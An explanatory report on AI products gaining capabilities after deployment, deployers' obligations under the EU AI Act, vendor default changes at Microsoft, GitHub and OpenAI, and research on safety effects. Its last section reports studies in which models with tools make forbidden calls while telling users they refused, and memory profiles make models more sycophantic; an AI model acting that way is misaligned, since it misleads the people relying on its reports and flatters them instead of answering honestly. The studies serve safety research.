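# Capability Expansions After Deployment and the Obligations of Existing Deployers

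## What counts as a capability expansion, and who is the deployer?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence license a product, such as a chatbot, meeting assistant or document tool, from a supplier. The supplier runs the product on its own servers and keeps changing it after the customer signs the contract. Some changes make the product faster or more accurate. Others add abilities it lacked when the customer approved it. For example, a text assistant might start to accept speech, keep notes on its users from week to week, or gain permission to send email. By then the customer has usually assessed the product's risks, told people what it does and decided which legal rules apply to it. Whether those decisions still hold is partly a legal question and partly a practical one, and answering either part requires defining some terms.

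### From the model to the person affected

Most of the vocabulary comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. A model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds at least an interface, and usually much more. If the system is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes, as an ordinary workplace chat assistant can, it is a general-purpose AI system.

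The provider is the organisation that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its professional activity. The system's output affects a third group of people, some of whom never use the system.

In an invented example, a housing association licenses a text assistant in March to answer tenants' questions about repairs. One company trained the model, a software firm built a product around it, the housing association is the deployer, and the tenants are the people affected. Under the Act, a deployer always deploys a system, not a model on its own.

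One company can be both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" under Article 3 includes supplying a system for one's own use. A bank that builds an assistant on a licensed model and gives it to its staff under the bank's own name is both provider and deployer of the assistant, while the model's developer remains the provider of the model. The roles are harder to assign when development is outsourced. A provider may be someone who "has" a system developed, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the question of how much control over a contractor this requires.

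A company can also become a provider through what it does with a licensed product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds on it a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the Act's term for products and uses that carry its heaviest duties short of a ban.

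### Four kinds of expansion

A capability expansion is a change after deployment that lets a system do a kind of thing it could not do before. The phrase is a working term, not a statutory one.

The most visible kind of capability expansion is a new modality, meaning a new type of input or output such as images, speech or video. When the housing association's assistant begins to take phone calls, tenants who would never have typed a message start to use it, and it now receives their voices and any background sound from their homes.

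Another kind of capability expansion is a new tool or data connection. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over several steps), defines a tool as a callable component that operates independently of the agent's model. Web search and a link to the tenancy database are both examples. The survey also counts memory as a tool, which makes sense from an engineering standpoint because a model can query a memory store much as it queries a search engine. But memory raises different questions for a deployer, because it lets the system keep what people have told it for longer, whereas other tools widen what the system can reach.

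Memory deserves separate treatment. It is information that a system keeps from one session and uses in later ones, so two tenants can ask the same question in June and get different answers because of what each wrote in April. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, uses θ for the model's trained parameters and Σ for the scaffold, which is the operational apparatus around the model, including memory. An update turns Σₜ into Σₜ₊₁ while θₜ₊₁ = θₜ, so the agent behaves differently even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

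The remaining kind of expansion is greater freedom to act, meaning that a person must approve fewer of the system's steps. This does not require a new tool. For example, an assistant that could already draft a work order for a plumber might get permission to send it. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy", so the product counts as an AI system both before and after the change.

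Several other changes look similar but are not expansions. A newer model may do the same task better, as when a vendor of recruitment software, in one of Schnurr's examples, swaps in a model that alters the accuracy of its predictions. The distinction is not sharp, however. If the old model garbled most messages in Polish and its successor reads nearly all of them correctly, Polish-speaking tenants have in effect gained a service. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns US government agencies, offers a helpful test, which is whether the update changes which factors drive the output. Better Polish mostly does not change them, but memory plainly does, because answers now depend on earlier conversations.

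Drift is a change in performance when the supplier has added no new function. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists the usual symptoms: lower accuracy, refusals of requests that the service used to accept, and faults in output that other software has to read. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured a case of drift by having models from five providers act as investors. The models decided which startups to back and with how much money, and the only things that varied between founders were their gender, their origin and the university they had attended. One model, called by the same identifier a year later, still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as much as before. That change matters to anyone relying on the first audit, but the model gained no new capability between 2025 and 2026.

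Finally, deployers can make changes themselves. Schnurr imagines a retailer whose HR department takes a system assessed for screening outside applicants, adds staff performance reviews to use it for internal promotion decisions, and also adds analysis of video recordings. These are new capabilities in the ordinary sense, but the retailer chose to add them. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or repurposes another system so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's obligations. A deployer is in a more awkward position when its product gains capabilities without any change on its part.

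### Where the model ends

A supplier can truthfully report that its model has not changed even if the product gained speech, memory and access to a mailbox that month, because these features can be added to the system around the model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) examined the boundary between model and system in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screening 896 academic papers and reviewing more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that definitions of "AI model" were sparse and often derivative, and traced much of the confusion to successive papers from the OECD, whose wording the EU largely adopted.

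Sun and colleagues propose narrow definitions of their own. A model consists of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that joins these to any other components. In a typical language-model product, they count the weights as part of the model, along with any adapter, a small set of additional trained numbers that a developer attaches to a frozen model. They exclude the database from which the product retrieves documents, and they include input and output filters only if those filters contain trained parameters.

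Under this scheme, memory, approval settings and tools are outside the model. A new modality can be inside or outside it. The supplier may train a model that takes in audio directly, or may put a separate transcription model in front of the old one, and a tenant on the telephone could not tell the difference. Version pinning, which fixes a deployment to one dated version of a model, is therefore weaker protection than it sounds, because the other components can still change.

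This careful scheme leaves gaps where a deployer most needs an answer. Sun and colleagues do not settle whether an agent's tools or the data behind a retrieval function are part of the system. If they are not, connecting the repairs assistant to the rent-arrears database would not count as changing the system, though tenants would expect it to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) suggest a wide reading, since they include applications and operating systems in the software that makes a system "machine-based". It is also unclear whether the system prompt, the standing instructions a supplier gives a model, is part of the system. Sun and colleagues' discussion allows that a stored prompt can be a core component, but their summary treats it as only an input.

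Suppliers' labels are little help in telling whether a document covers only the model or also the system around it. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, as the documents came to cover more than the model. Google DeepMind kept the title "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document also describes product-level safety filtering.

The line between model provider and deployer can affect criminal liability. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that explicit output was inherent to the model. The court looked instead at how they had set it up, including the system prompts and the safety configuration.

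It also affects proposals for reform. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) observes that governance frameworks focus mainly on the model, although many changes occur elsewhere in the product. The paper would require full re-evaluation when a change shifts benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters which requests the model refuses, or introduces a new dangerous capability. A change to a component, such as tool access or the system prompt, would require only a logged disclosure, and a new mailbox connection would normally fall into this category. That requirement seems too light, because access to the mailbox may matter far more to a deployer than a few points on a benchmark.

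Sometimes the altered part is outside the deployer's system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor's product scores patients' surgical risk and another vendor's ward alarm sets its thresholds from those scores. The first vendor recalibrates its score under a plan it declared in advance, and the score becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed it.

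### How an expansion arrives, and how quietly

A provider can expand a product's capabilities by replacing the model behind an unchanged name. Facchini records that since 8 October 2026 Google has redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases in nineteen months behind DeepSeek's single identifier deepseek-chat. The replacement may change only quality, but if the newer model also accepts images, products built on it may begin to accept them too.

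Suppliers also add features to the application itself that are on by default for every customer unless an administrator switches them off. Or they publish a connector, which is a ready-made link to a service such as a calendar or file store. In some products, an individual employee can enable a connector. The least noticeable change is to a setting. If the supplier changes the default from "ask before sending" to "send", the assistant has more freedom to act even though no new button appears.

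Suppliers vary in how much they tell deployers about these changes. At one extreme, the supplier announces nothing, and the deployer finds out only by noticing the change. Abraham and Bucknall reserve the term "silent update" for roughly this case, in which a change materially affects what users experience without corresponding public disclosure.

In other cases, the supplier announces the change, but only in its release notes. Eight of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined keep such notes. The notes cover launches and prices well but changes to existing services much less consistently, and only two of the nine providers explicitly flag changes relevant to safety. A change listed there with a version and a date is no longer silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, but a housing association with nobody assigned to read a developer changelog would probably miss it.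 Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, make a similar point about users. News of an update may not exist in usable form, may be buried in technical documents, or may reach people who cannot act on it. They also warn that announcing every update would overload everyone, so more notices would not necessarily solve the problem.

In the mildest case, the supplier announces a feature to administrators and then switches it on by default. The change is not strictly silent, because someone in the organisation was told, but inaction counts as acceptance. If the administrator is on leave, or files the message with routine IT notices, the feature goes live, and the colleague who wrote the risk assessment may first hear of it from a tenant.

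### What the deployer has already settled

That colleague's document, a risk assessment, is one of three things a deployer has typically fixed by this point. Some risk assessments are informal, but legislation defines two kinds. The EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require a data protection impact assessment, a written risk analysis, before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The AI Act requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, an analysis of how a high-risk system may affect people's rights, before they first use the system. Lawmakers have postponed the Act's high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, as Schnurr notes, so for now a deployer is more likely to have a data protection assessment on file.

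The deployer has also made disclosures: a privacy notice, a line telling tenants that they are writing to a machine, and perhaps a staff policy on what employees may paste into the system. It has settled on a legal classification too. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) sets out the two ways a system can be high-risk under the AI Act. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, under listed EU laws on goods such as medical devices and lifts. Or its intended purpose may be among the Act's listed uses, which include recruitment, education and law enforcement. Intended purpose means the use that the provider gives for the system in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The deployer writes none of those, so a provider's launch announcement for a new feature can affect the classification of a product that the deployer bought months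 earlier.

All three describe the product as it stood on one date. Facchini calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object", and the same is true of a notice to tenants. High-risk systems have an agreed baseline in the provider's conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before supply. The assessment fixes the intended purpose and the changes the provider foresaw, so a regulator can compare a later version with it to decide whether the change is a "substantial modification". Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems have no such baseline. For the repairs assistant, the fullest record of what the product could do in March may be the housing association's own risk assessment, if it includes the facts that the assistant could not take calls and kept nothing between conversations.

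## What have AI products gained after customers adopted them?

Between autumn 2025 and the end of 2026, Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI added major functions to AI products that businesses, universities and public bodies were already using. Most of the details below come from the companies' notices to administrators, the customers' IT staff who control the products' settings. The cases include functions the companies switched on and functions they left switched off, because both were common.

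### A second model supplier in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Excel, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. In September 2025 Microsoft let customers opt in to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, as an alternative to OpenAI's models in parts of the product, including Researcher, an agent for longer research tasks. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025), customers got little auditing detail when Researcher used Claude, and the whole feature looked rushed.

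On 8 December 2025 Microsoft announced that Anthropic would be a subprocessor, meaning that it would handle customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's data protection terms. Administrators had 30 days to decide whether to opt out before Microsoft was due to turn on Anthropic's Claude by default for most commercial customers on 7 January 2026, according to itelio's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*, a copy of the notice.

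Microsoft left Claude off by default in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Claude fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to process European customers' data within the region. Microsoft did not offer Claude at all on its separate government clouds. That exclusion depends on which cloud a customer uses, so a British council on the ordinary commercial service would count as a commercial customer.

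In spring 2026, Microsoft's settings for Claude in Europe became hard to follow. Microsoft added Claude to Copilot Chat by early April and kept it opt-in for Europe, according to itelio's *Anthropic Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Claude in the Office apps had a separate setting and default. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, a copy of another notice, gives 4 May as the date Microsoft would turn that setting on, although Claude would process the data outside the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft wrote in its documentation that the setting was on for European customers whose accounts were created after 25 March 2026, and told customers with older accounts to check their default in the Message Center, its noticeboard for administrators. When Microsoft (2026) announced on 30 April that Claude would be able to edit Word documents,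 it left that function off in Europe. By June, a European organisation could have had Claude on in Excel but off in Word and Copilot Chat without its administrators changing any settings.

In July Microsoft made a similar change involving OpenAI, whose models Copilot already used. OpenAI would now run some of those models itself, which Microsoft said would allow faster updates. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the new arrangement was introduced on 9 July but initially switched off, and Microsoft would turn it on automatically on 24 July unless an administrator opted out.

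The European exception for Claude will end on 9 December 2026, according to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*, a trade digest of Microsoft's notices. Microsoft will then turn Claude on for UK, EU and EFTA customers that have not chosen a setting. For EU and EFTA customers, Microsoft is moving Claude's processing inside the EU Data Boundary. UK customers are losing the opt-in without gaining that safeguard, because they are outside the boundary and Microsoft has announced no commitment to process their data in the UK. The processing takes place in the United States, according to press reports that ChangePilot cites.

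The December change also overrides some organisations' deliberate choice to allow Claude only in Copilot inside the Office apps. Microsoft is retiring that option and moving those customers to "All users", which makes Claude available across Copilot and in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Microsoft will keep settings that allow Claude for everyone, no one, or specific users and groups. It began offering the last of these only in late April 2026. Before then, an administrator had to accept or refuse an outside model supplier for the whole organisation.

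Customers' documents now go to a second model supplier and sometimes to another continent. This may not amount to a capability expansion, but a risk assessment from early 2025 would not have covered either change.

### Agents and memory in Copilot

Microsoft added some functions to Copilot with much less publicity. In the week to 3 November 2026, it released an agent that creates lists from written requests in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The agent's entry is in release notes about 120,000 words long. Microsoft also gives new features to some users within an organisation before others, so two colleagues may have different versions of Copilot on the same day.

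Microsoft is introducing three larger products, Cowork, Code and Autopilot, more cautiously. ChangePilot reports that licensed Copilot users will see them from the end of January 2027, and that administrators can decide beforehand how to handle access requests. Customers pay for these products by use, so administrators have a financial reason to control access as well as a security one.

Copilot is also gaining memory in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. ChangePilot lists this last in a table of ten changes, marks it "Rolling out" without a date, and advises administrators to review their guidance on memory. Yet memory is a clearer capability expansion than the switch to Claude, which the table lists first.

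### GitHub Copilot and the meaning of "unconfigured"

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells a separate programming assistant, also named Copilot. On 3 November 2025, GitHub (2025) gave administrators a switch for agent mode, in which Copilot carries out multi-step programming tasks in the developer's editor. Agent mode had already been on for all users, so GitHub set the switch to "Enabled" to avoid disruption. A day later, GitHub (2025) fixed a fault in its settings so that organisations would default to "Disabled" if their parent enterprise left a policy "Unconfigured". From this, an administrator could reasonably have concluded that leaving a policy alone kept the function off.

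In 2026 GitHub reversed that rule, starting with models. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), a notice dated 30 July, gave administrators 28 days to choose a setting. After that, models they had never configured and models GitHub added later would follow a new global default of "on". GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) then announced that the policy would reach customers at different times between 26 August and 1 September.

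GitHub exempted open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and models that its data retention agreement does not cover. The exemption still applied in November, when GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5.2. Because that model requires data retention, GitHub left it off until a customer's administrator turned it on. GitHub listed no such condition for Gemini 4 Carbon, which it added in the same batch.

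On 24 September GitHub announced the same approach for features, which Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) describes. Administrators again had 28 days, until 22 October, to enable features, disable them, or leave the decision to each organisation within the enterprise. If they did nothing, GitHub would turn on every eligible feature they had not configured, and future features would also be on by default. GitHub kept administrators' existing explicit choices and left preview features as opt-in. It also added a banner to the settings showing the number of unconfigured policies.

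The most significant item in the October change was the policy on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* advises clients never to leave this setting to a default, because it lets Copilot reach well beyond the code. The policy permits connections without creating any, but a company that had assessed Copilot as a tool for suggesting code could find its developers free to link it to the customer database.

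On 28 August, under a heading about policies and billing, GitHub (2026) announced another change. It would merge its chat assistant, on the web and on phones, with its cloud agent and replace their separate policies with a single one. The German trade writer Cornelißen (2026) noted in *Copilot-Umbau* that, according to the small print, GitHub would keep chat data permanently instead of for 28 days once the merger began, on 28 September at the earliest. Any privacy notice that gave the 28-day period would then be wrong, although longer storage does not by itself give the assistant memory.

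### Voice, agents and history in ChatGPT

OpenAI sells ChatGPT to companies as ChatGPT Enterprise and to universities as ChatGPT Edu. On 23 July 2026, it announced two large additions to both, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. One was ChatGPT Work, which can produce documents and spreadsheets, use connected apps and operate a web browser. OpenAI turned Work on for members of customers' workspaces unless an owner or administrator turned it off, and the announcement included no waiting period.

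The other addition was a new voice mode, Live. ChatGPT could already hold spoken conversations, and Live mainly expanded what users could do by voice. In the desktop app, they could tell ChatGPT to control the computer and coordinate several agents. For the first two weeks, workspace members could use Live only if an owner had enabled both Voice and a separate early-access setting. On 7 August OpenAI made Live the default wherever Voice was on, and let users upload files during a conversation. On 23 September it added connected apps on the web and on phones, and brought Voice to Work on both.

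OpenAI kept existing restrictions, so a plugin that an administrator had blocked stayed blocked. But Voice in Work requires only that Voice and Work are both on, and Work was on by default. An organisation that had allowed Voice for spoken conversation and had not changed its settings since met both conditions by late September.

OpenAI was more careful with Computer History, which it released to Enterprise customers on 13 August. The feature records what a person does in selected Mac apps and websites, though not screenshots or sound, so that ChatGPT can use the record as context later. It is a form of memory that draws on far more than past conversations. OpenAI left it off by default, so an administrator must grant access by role and each member must then opt in. Members can pause it, choose which apps it covers and delete entries. OpenAI initially withheld the feature from the European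 Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, then released it there on 20 August with the same opt-in terms.

The 29 September release added many more functions, mainly for Enterprise customers. Staff could mention ChatGPT in a Slack or Microsoft Teams channel and have it answer there. A team could set up a recurring task, such as posting a weekly project update, to run on a schedule or a trigger. Members could share one connection to an outside service instead of each connecting an account. Programming tasks could continue in the cloud while the user's computer was asleep. ChatGPT, which members had mostly used alone in a private window, could now take part in group conversations and do recurring work for a team.

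Most of these functions needed an administrator to act first. Someone had to install ChatGPT in Slack or Teams and approve the connections for team tasks. OpenAI also disabled by default a setting that let Sites, the web pages and small apps that members build in ChatGPT, read data from connected apps. Enterprise and Edu administrators had to enable GPT-6.1 Sol, a new model in the same release, before anyone could use it.

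On 17 September, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Word to Enterprise and Edu customers as a sidebar that drafts, summarises and revises text inside a document. Administrators could turn it on at once, and from 1 October it would be on by default. An organisation could still block it in either of two places, because the administrator of its Microsoft 365 account also had to allow the add-in. Customers that already allowed the same add-in for Excel or PowerPoint would have given this permission.

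### The cases side by side

In the table, notice runs from a company's announcement to the day the default took effect. Companies may also have written to some customers directly, so a few administrators may have known earlier.

| Change and date | Before and after | Default | Notice | Who could refuse | Regional exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 7 January 2026 | Claude only by opt-in; then in many Copilot features | On | 30 days | Administrators | Off in the EU, EFTA and UK; unavailable on government clouds |
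| Claude in Copilot for Europe, due 9 December 2026 | Claude off, or on only in Office apps; then across Copilot | On, unless the customer chose all, no or specific users | At least 7 days | Administrators | Processing inside the EU Data Boundary for the EU and EFTA, but not the UK |
| GitHub Copilot's unconfigured features, 22 October 2026 | Features awaited a decision; then available to users, including links to outside tools | On | 28 days | Enterprise and organisation administrators | None listed |
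| ChatGPT Work, 23 July 2026 | Chat; then also document creation, connected apps and browser use | On | None stated | Workspace owners and administrators | None listed |
| Live voice in ChatGPT, 7 August 2026 | Spoken conversation; then also spoken control of a computer and agents | On where Voice was already on | 15 days | Workspace owners | None listed |
| Computer History in ChatGPT, 13 August 2026 | No record of activity outside ChatGPT; then a record for later use | Off | Not applicable | Administrators, then each member | Unavailable in the EEA, Switzerland and UK until 20 August |
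| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release, 29 September 2026 | Mainly individual use; then shared tasks, team chat and cloud work | Mostly off until an administrator acted | Same day | Administrators | Existing regional limits on Sites |
| ChatGPT for Word, 1 October 2026 | No ChatGPT in Word; then a sidebar that drafts and edits | On | 14 days | ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 administrators | None listed |

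Eight cases from two corporate groups (Microsoft owns GitHub) are too few to establish how often AI suppliers in general switch on new functions, but they are enough to compare how these suppliers treated different kinds of function.

### Which functions arrived switched on

Contract terms explain Microsoft's and GitHub's defaults for new models better than capability does. Microsoft turned Claude on by default in January, once Anthropic came under its data protection terms, and is doing the same in the EU as Claude enters the EU Data Boundary. GitHub turns on new models by default only if its data retention agreement covers them. The UK is an exception, since Microsoft is changing the default there without a local processing commitment.

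This approach addresses a real concern about who receives the customer's data and on what terms, but it does little for a deployer concerned about what the product can now do. With GitHub's October change, for example, a company's code may stay under the same contract while Copilot gains permission to use outside tools.

OpenAI seems to have chosen its defaults differently. It switched on functions that respond to a member's request, such as Work, Live and ChatGPT for Word, but left off those that collect information in the background, publish content publicly or start work without a new request. For example, administrators had to enable the tasks it introduced on 25 August, which start when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives.

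One exception is a plugin OpenAI released on 20 August that can read, search and send text messages from a Mac. OpenAI put it under the existing control for Computer Use, the function that lets ChatGPT operate other programs, instead of creating a separate opt-in. By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve each message and its recipients. But an administrator who had approved Computer Use in June would not have been thinking about employees' private text messages.

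OpenAI uses a similar compromise for connected apps generally. A default introduced in June 2026 lets ChatGPT read from an app without asking. ChatGPT must ask before taking an action that could have significant effects outside ChatGPT, disclose sensitive information or be hard to undo, according to *ChatGPT Enterprise un Edu — laidiena piezīmes*, the Latvian edition of OpenAI's release notes.

Earlier approvals also carried over to later products. On 7 October, OpenAI released GPT-6 in ordinary chat under the access setting that customers had already chosen for GPT-6 Sol, and it gave administrators no new preview period.

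### How much warning customers had

The suppliers allowed at most about a month before functions came on by default. Microsoft allowed 30 days for Claude in January and 15 for the OpenAI-operated models in July. GitHub allowed 28 days for both models and features. OpenAI allowed about two weeks for Live and for Word, but stated no waiting period for Work, although Work may be the largest expansion of the three.

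OpenAI sometimes gave longer notice when it removed a feature. On 11 September it told Enterprise customers that it planned to retire custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that members build, with a standard retirement date of 11 December. But in its notes of 10 August, it gave customers four days' notice before disabling the connections that individual members had used to sync data from services such as Google Drive.

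The announced date was often only approximate. In February 2026, a month after the official default date, Microsoft told customers that adding Claude to Researcher was taking longer than planned. GitHub rolled out its new model policy over a week. A deployer that wants to record when its product changed may therefore have to check the product itself and, with Microsoft's staged releases, more than one user's account.

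### Who got an opt-in, and for how long

Location gave customers the strongest protection. Microsoft kept Claude off by default in most of Copilot for European customers for a year, while most commercial customers elsewhere had a month to object. OpenAI tended to delay a feature in Europe instead of offering it on different terms. Besides Computer History, it initially withheld Record & Replay from the EU, the UK and Switzerland in June 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Business* release notes. That feature lets a user demonstrate a task once on a Mac and turn it into a reusable skill.

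Opt-in defaults and European exceptions did not last long in the cases with a known end date. Computer History reached Europe after a week. Live and ChatGPT for Word were opt-in for about two weeks, and Microsoft's European exception for Claude will have lasted a year and a day. Other functions, such as tasks triggered by incoming messages, remain opt-in in the latest notices, but they are only a few months old. A deployer that recorded "off by default" in its risk assessment would be wise to record the date too, and to have an administrator explicitly choose "off". GitHub has kept such choices through every change described here, but Microsoft's treatment of customers that allowed Claude only in Office apps suggests that a partial "yes" may not be preserved.

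GitHub has acknowledged the weakness of treating silence as agreement. In its August notice on models, it told customers it was considering requiring administrators to make an "explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one". Four weeks later, it announced the October change, which would turn on unconfigured features if nobody answered.

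## Do new modalities, tools and memory change the risk?

A new feature can make a deployer's risk assessment wrong in two ways. First, it can make a statement in the assessment untrue. If the housing association wrote that its repairs assistant keeps nothing between conversations, that becomes false when the supplier adds memory. Second, the feature can change how the assistant behaves, so that it goes along with requests the same model would have refused before. A deployer can find an untrue statement by reading the supplier's announcement, but detecting a change in behaviour takes an experiment, ideally one that runs the same model with and without the new feature.

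Researchers have published many such experiments since 2025, mostly on retrieval and memory. The experiments usually measure how often a model gives harmful answers or how readily it agrees with the user. They offer less evidence on everyday errors, such as sending a plumber to the wrong flat.

### Search and retrieval

In retrieval, a product searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. For example, an administrator might connect an assistant to the company's file store. Retrieval tends to make answers more accurate, and people might naturally expect it to make them safer too, at least when the organisation has chosen the documents.

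*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested that expectation on eleven models with 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Eight models behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs, generally for the worse. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, rose from 0.3% to 9.2% and spread from 7 risk categories to all 16.

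Only about one set of documents in twenty contained a harmful answer, and more than four-fifths of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with harmless documents. One model turned an article about why people deny climate change, and how to respond to them, into a speech promoting denial. In other cases the model added dangerous information from its training that it had withheld when it had no documents. An and colleagues suspect that being asked to summarise sources is too unlike the situations in which developers train models to refuse.

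Some models barely changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on its own and 0.7% when given harmless documents. Google's Gemma-7B seemed to become slightly safer, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test, so it may have been bad at using documents.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five small models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with open web search. Models generally refused fewer harmful or biased prompts once they could search. On one bias test, Llama 3.2 refused 80% of prompts on its own, 50% with Wikipedia and 46% with the web. A single retrieved document caused most of the decline. But retrieval also raised the same model's score for factual answers from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5 on questions about Wikipedia articles. Web search made no significant difference to safety on 250 harmless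 prompts, which is reassuring for deployers whose users mostly ask harmless questions.

The search-enabled models in that experiment also had different instructions, which told them to search and summarise. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have caused some of the decline, but conclude that the decline was largely independent of what the retrieved documents contained.

Later work casts doubt on that conclusion. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on the same 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows how often each model gave the correct, and therefore potentially dangerous, answer.

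| Model | No documents | Documents containing the answer | Documents on the topic only | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Documents containing the answer made every model much more dangerous. Unrelated documents made every model safer, though part of that safety was only apparent, because the models often declined on the grounds that the documents did not cover the question. Documents that were on the topic but did not contain the answer had mixed effects. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser had automated judges rate the answers for harm, Qwen did clearly worse with these documents than with none, and most of the other models did about the same or better.

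So the risk seems to depend more on what the connected collection contains than on the connection itself. A hospital that links its assistant to a toxicology library has more to reconsider than a council that links one to its holiday policy. This is an extrapolation, since all three experiments relied heavily on Wikipedia and none tested a current workplace product with its usual filters. The automated judges in the last experiment also agreed with each other only moderately.

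### Tools that act

Tools increase the risk even if the model behaves exactly as before, because a person can ignore a bad answer but cannot recall a payment once the model has sent it. The model may also behave differently with tools, because developers have mostly trained and tested refusals in conversation.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in a version for ordinary chat and in versions for a model with tools, such as one that retrieves patient records. Across five open models, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Cohere's Command R 7B had the lowest figure because it rarely used tools, but every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

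To explain this, the researchers also examined the models' internal activity and found that a pattern associated with refusing was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring the pattern prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool, so its weakening can be at most part of the cause. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) examines which components of an agent's context weaken its refusals.

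Gupta and colleagues' comparison is limited because the chat prompts did not mention tools, while the others named specific tools to use. Some of the gap may therefore come from the wording. The models were also fairly small or old.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 17,420 runs with simulated tools. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then told the user they could not help, so a written refusal is weak evidence that a model acted safely. Because every run included tools, the experiment does not show how adding them changes a model's behavior.

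A short instruction to check authorisation before using a tool raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call from 31% to 73%, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's share from 80% to 95%. Most of the runs were deliberate attempts at misuse, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted them about as often as before, but less private data appeared in their replies.

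Neither experiment varied how many steps a person had to approve, so they give only indirect evidence about letting models act more freely. But if a model sometimes makes a forbidden tool call while declining the request in its written reply, a supplier that removes an approval step may remove the only check that would have caught the call.

### Memory

A memory feature typically extracts short statements from a conversation, such as "the user is vegetarian", and stores them. It later inserts some or all of them into the prompt of a new conversation, where they may be irrelevant to the question.

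Memory can make a model too agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 students in the United States to use a chatbot for two weeks and condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas in which readers of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. With no history, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any fault in 30% of its answers. Adding a memory profile raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

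The full transcripts had much less effect on those three models, adding 2 to 12 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may have mattered more than the facts in it. Profiles did not significantly change Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, and transcripts did not affect GPT 5.1 either. The study used real conversations, which is rare, but the participants were all students and the researchers built the profiles instead of using a product's own memory.

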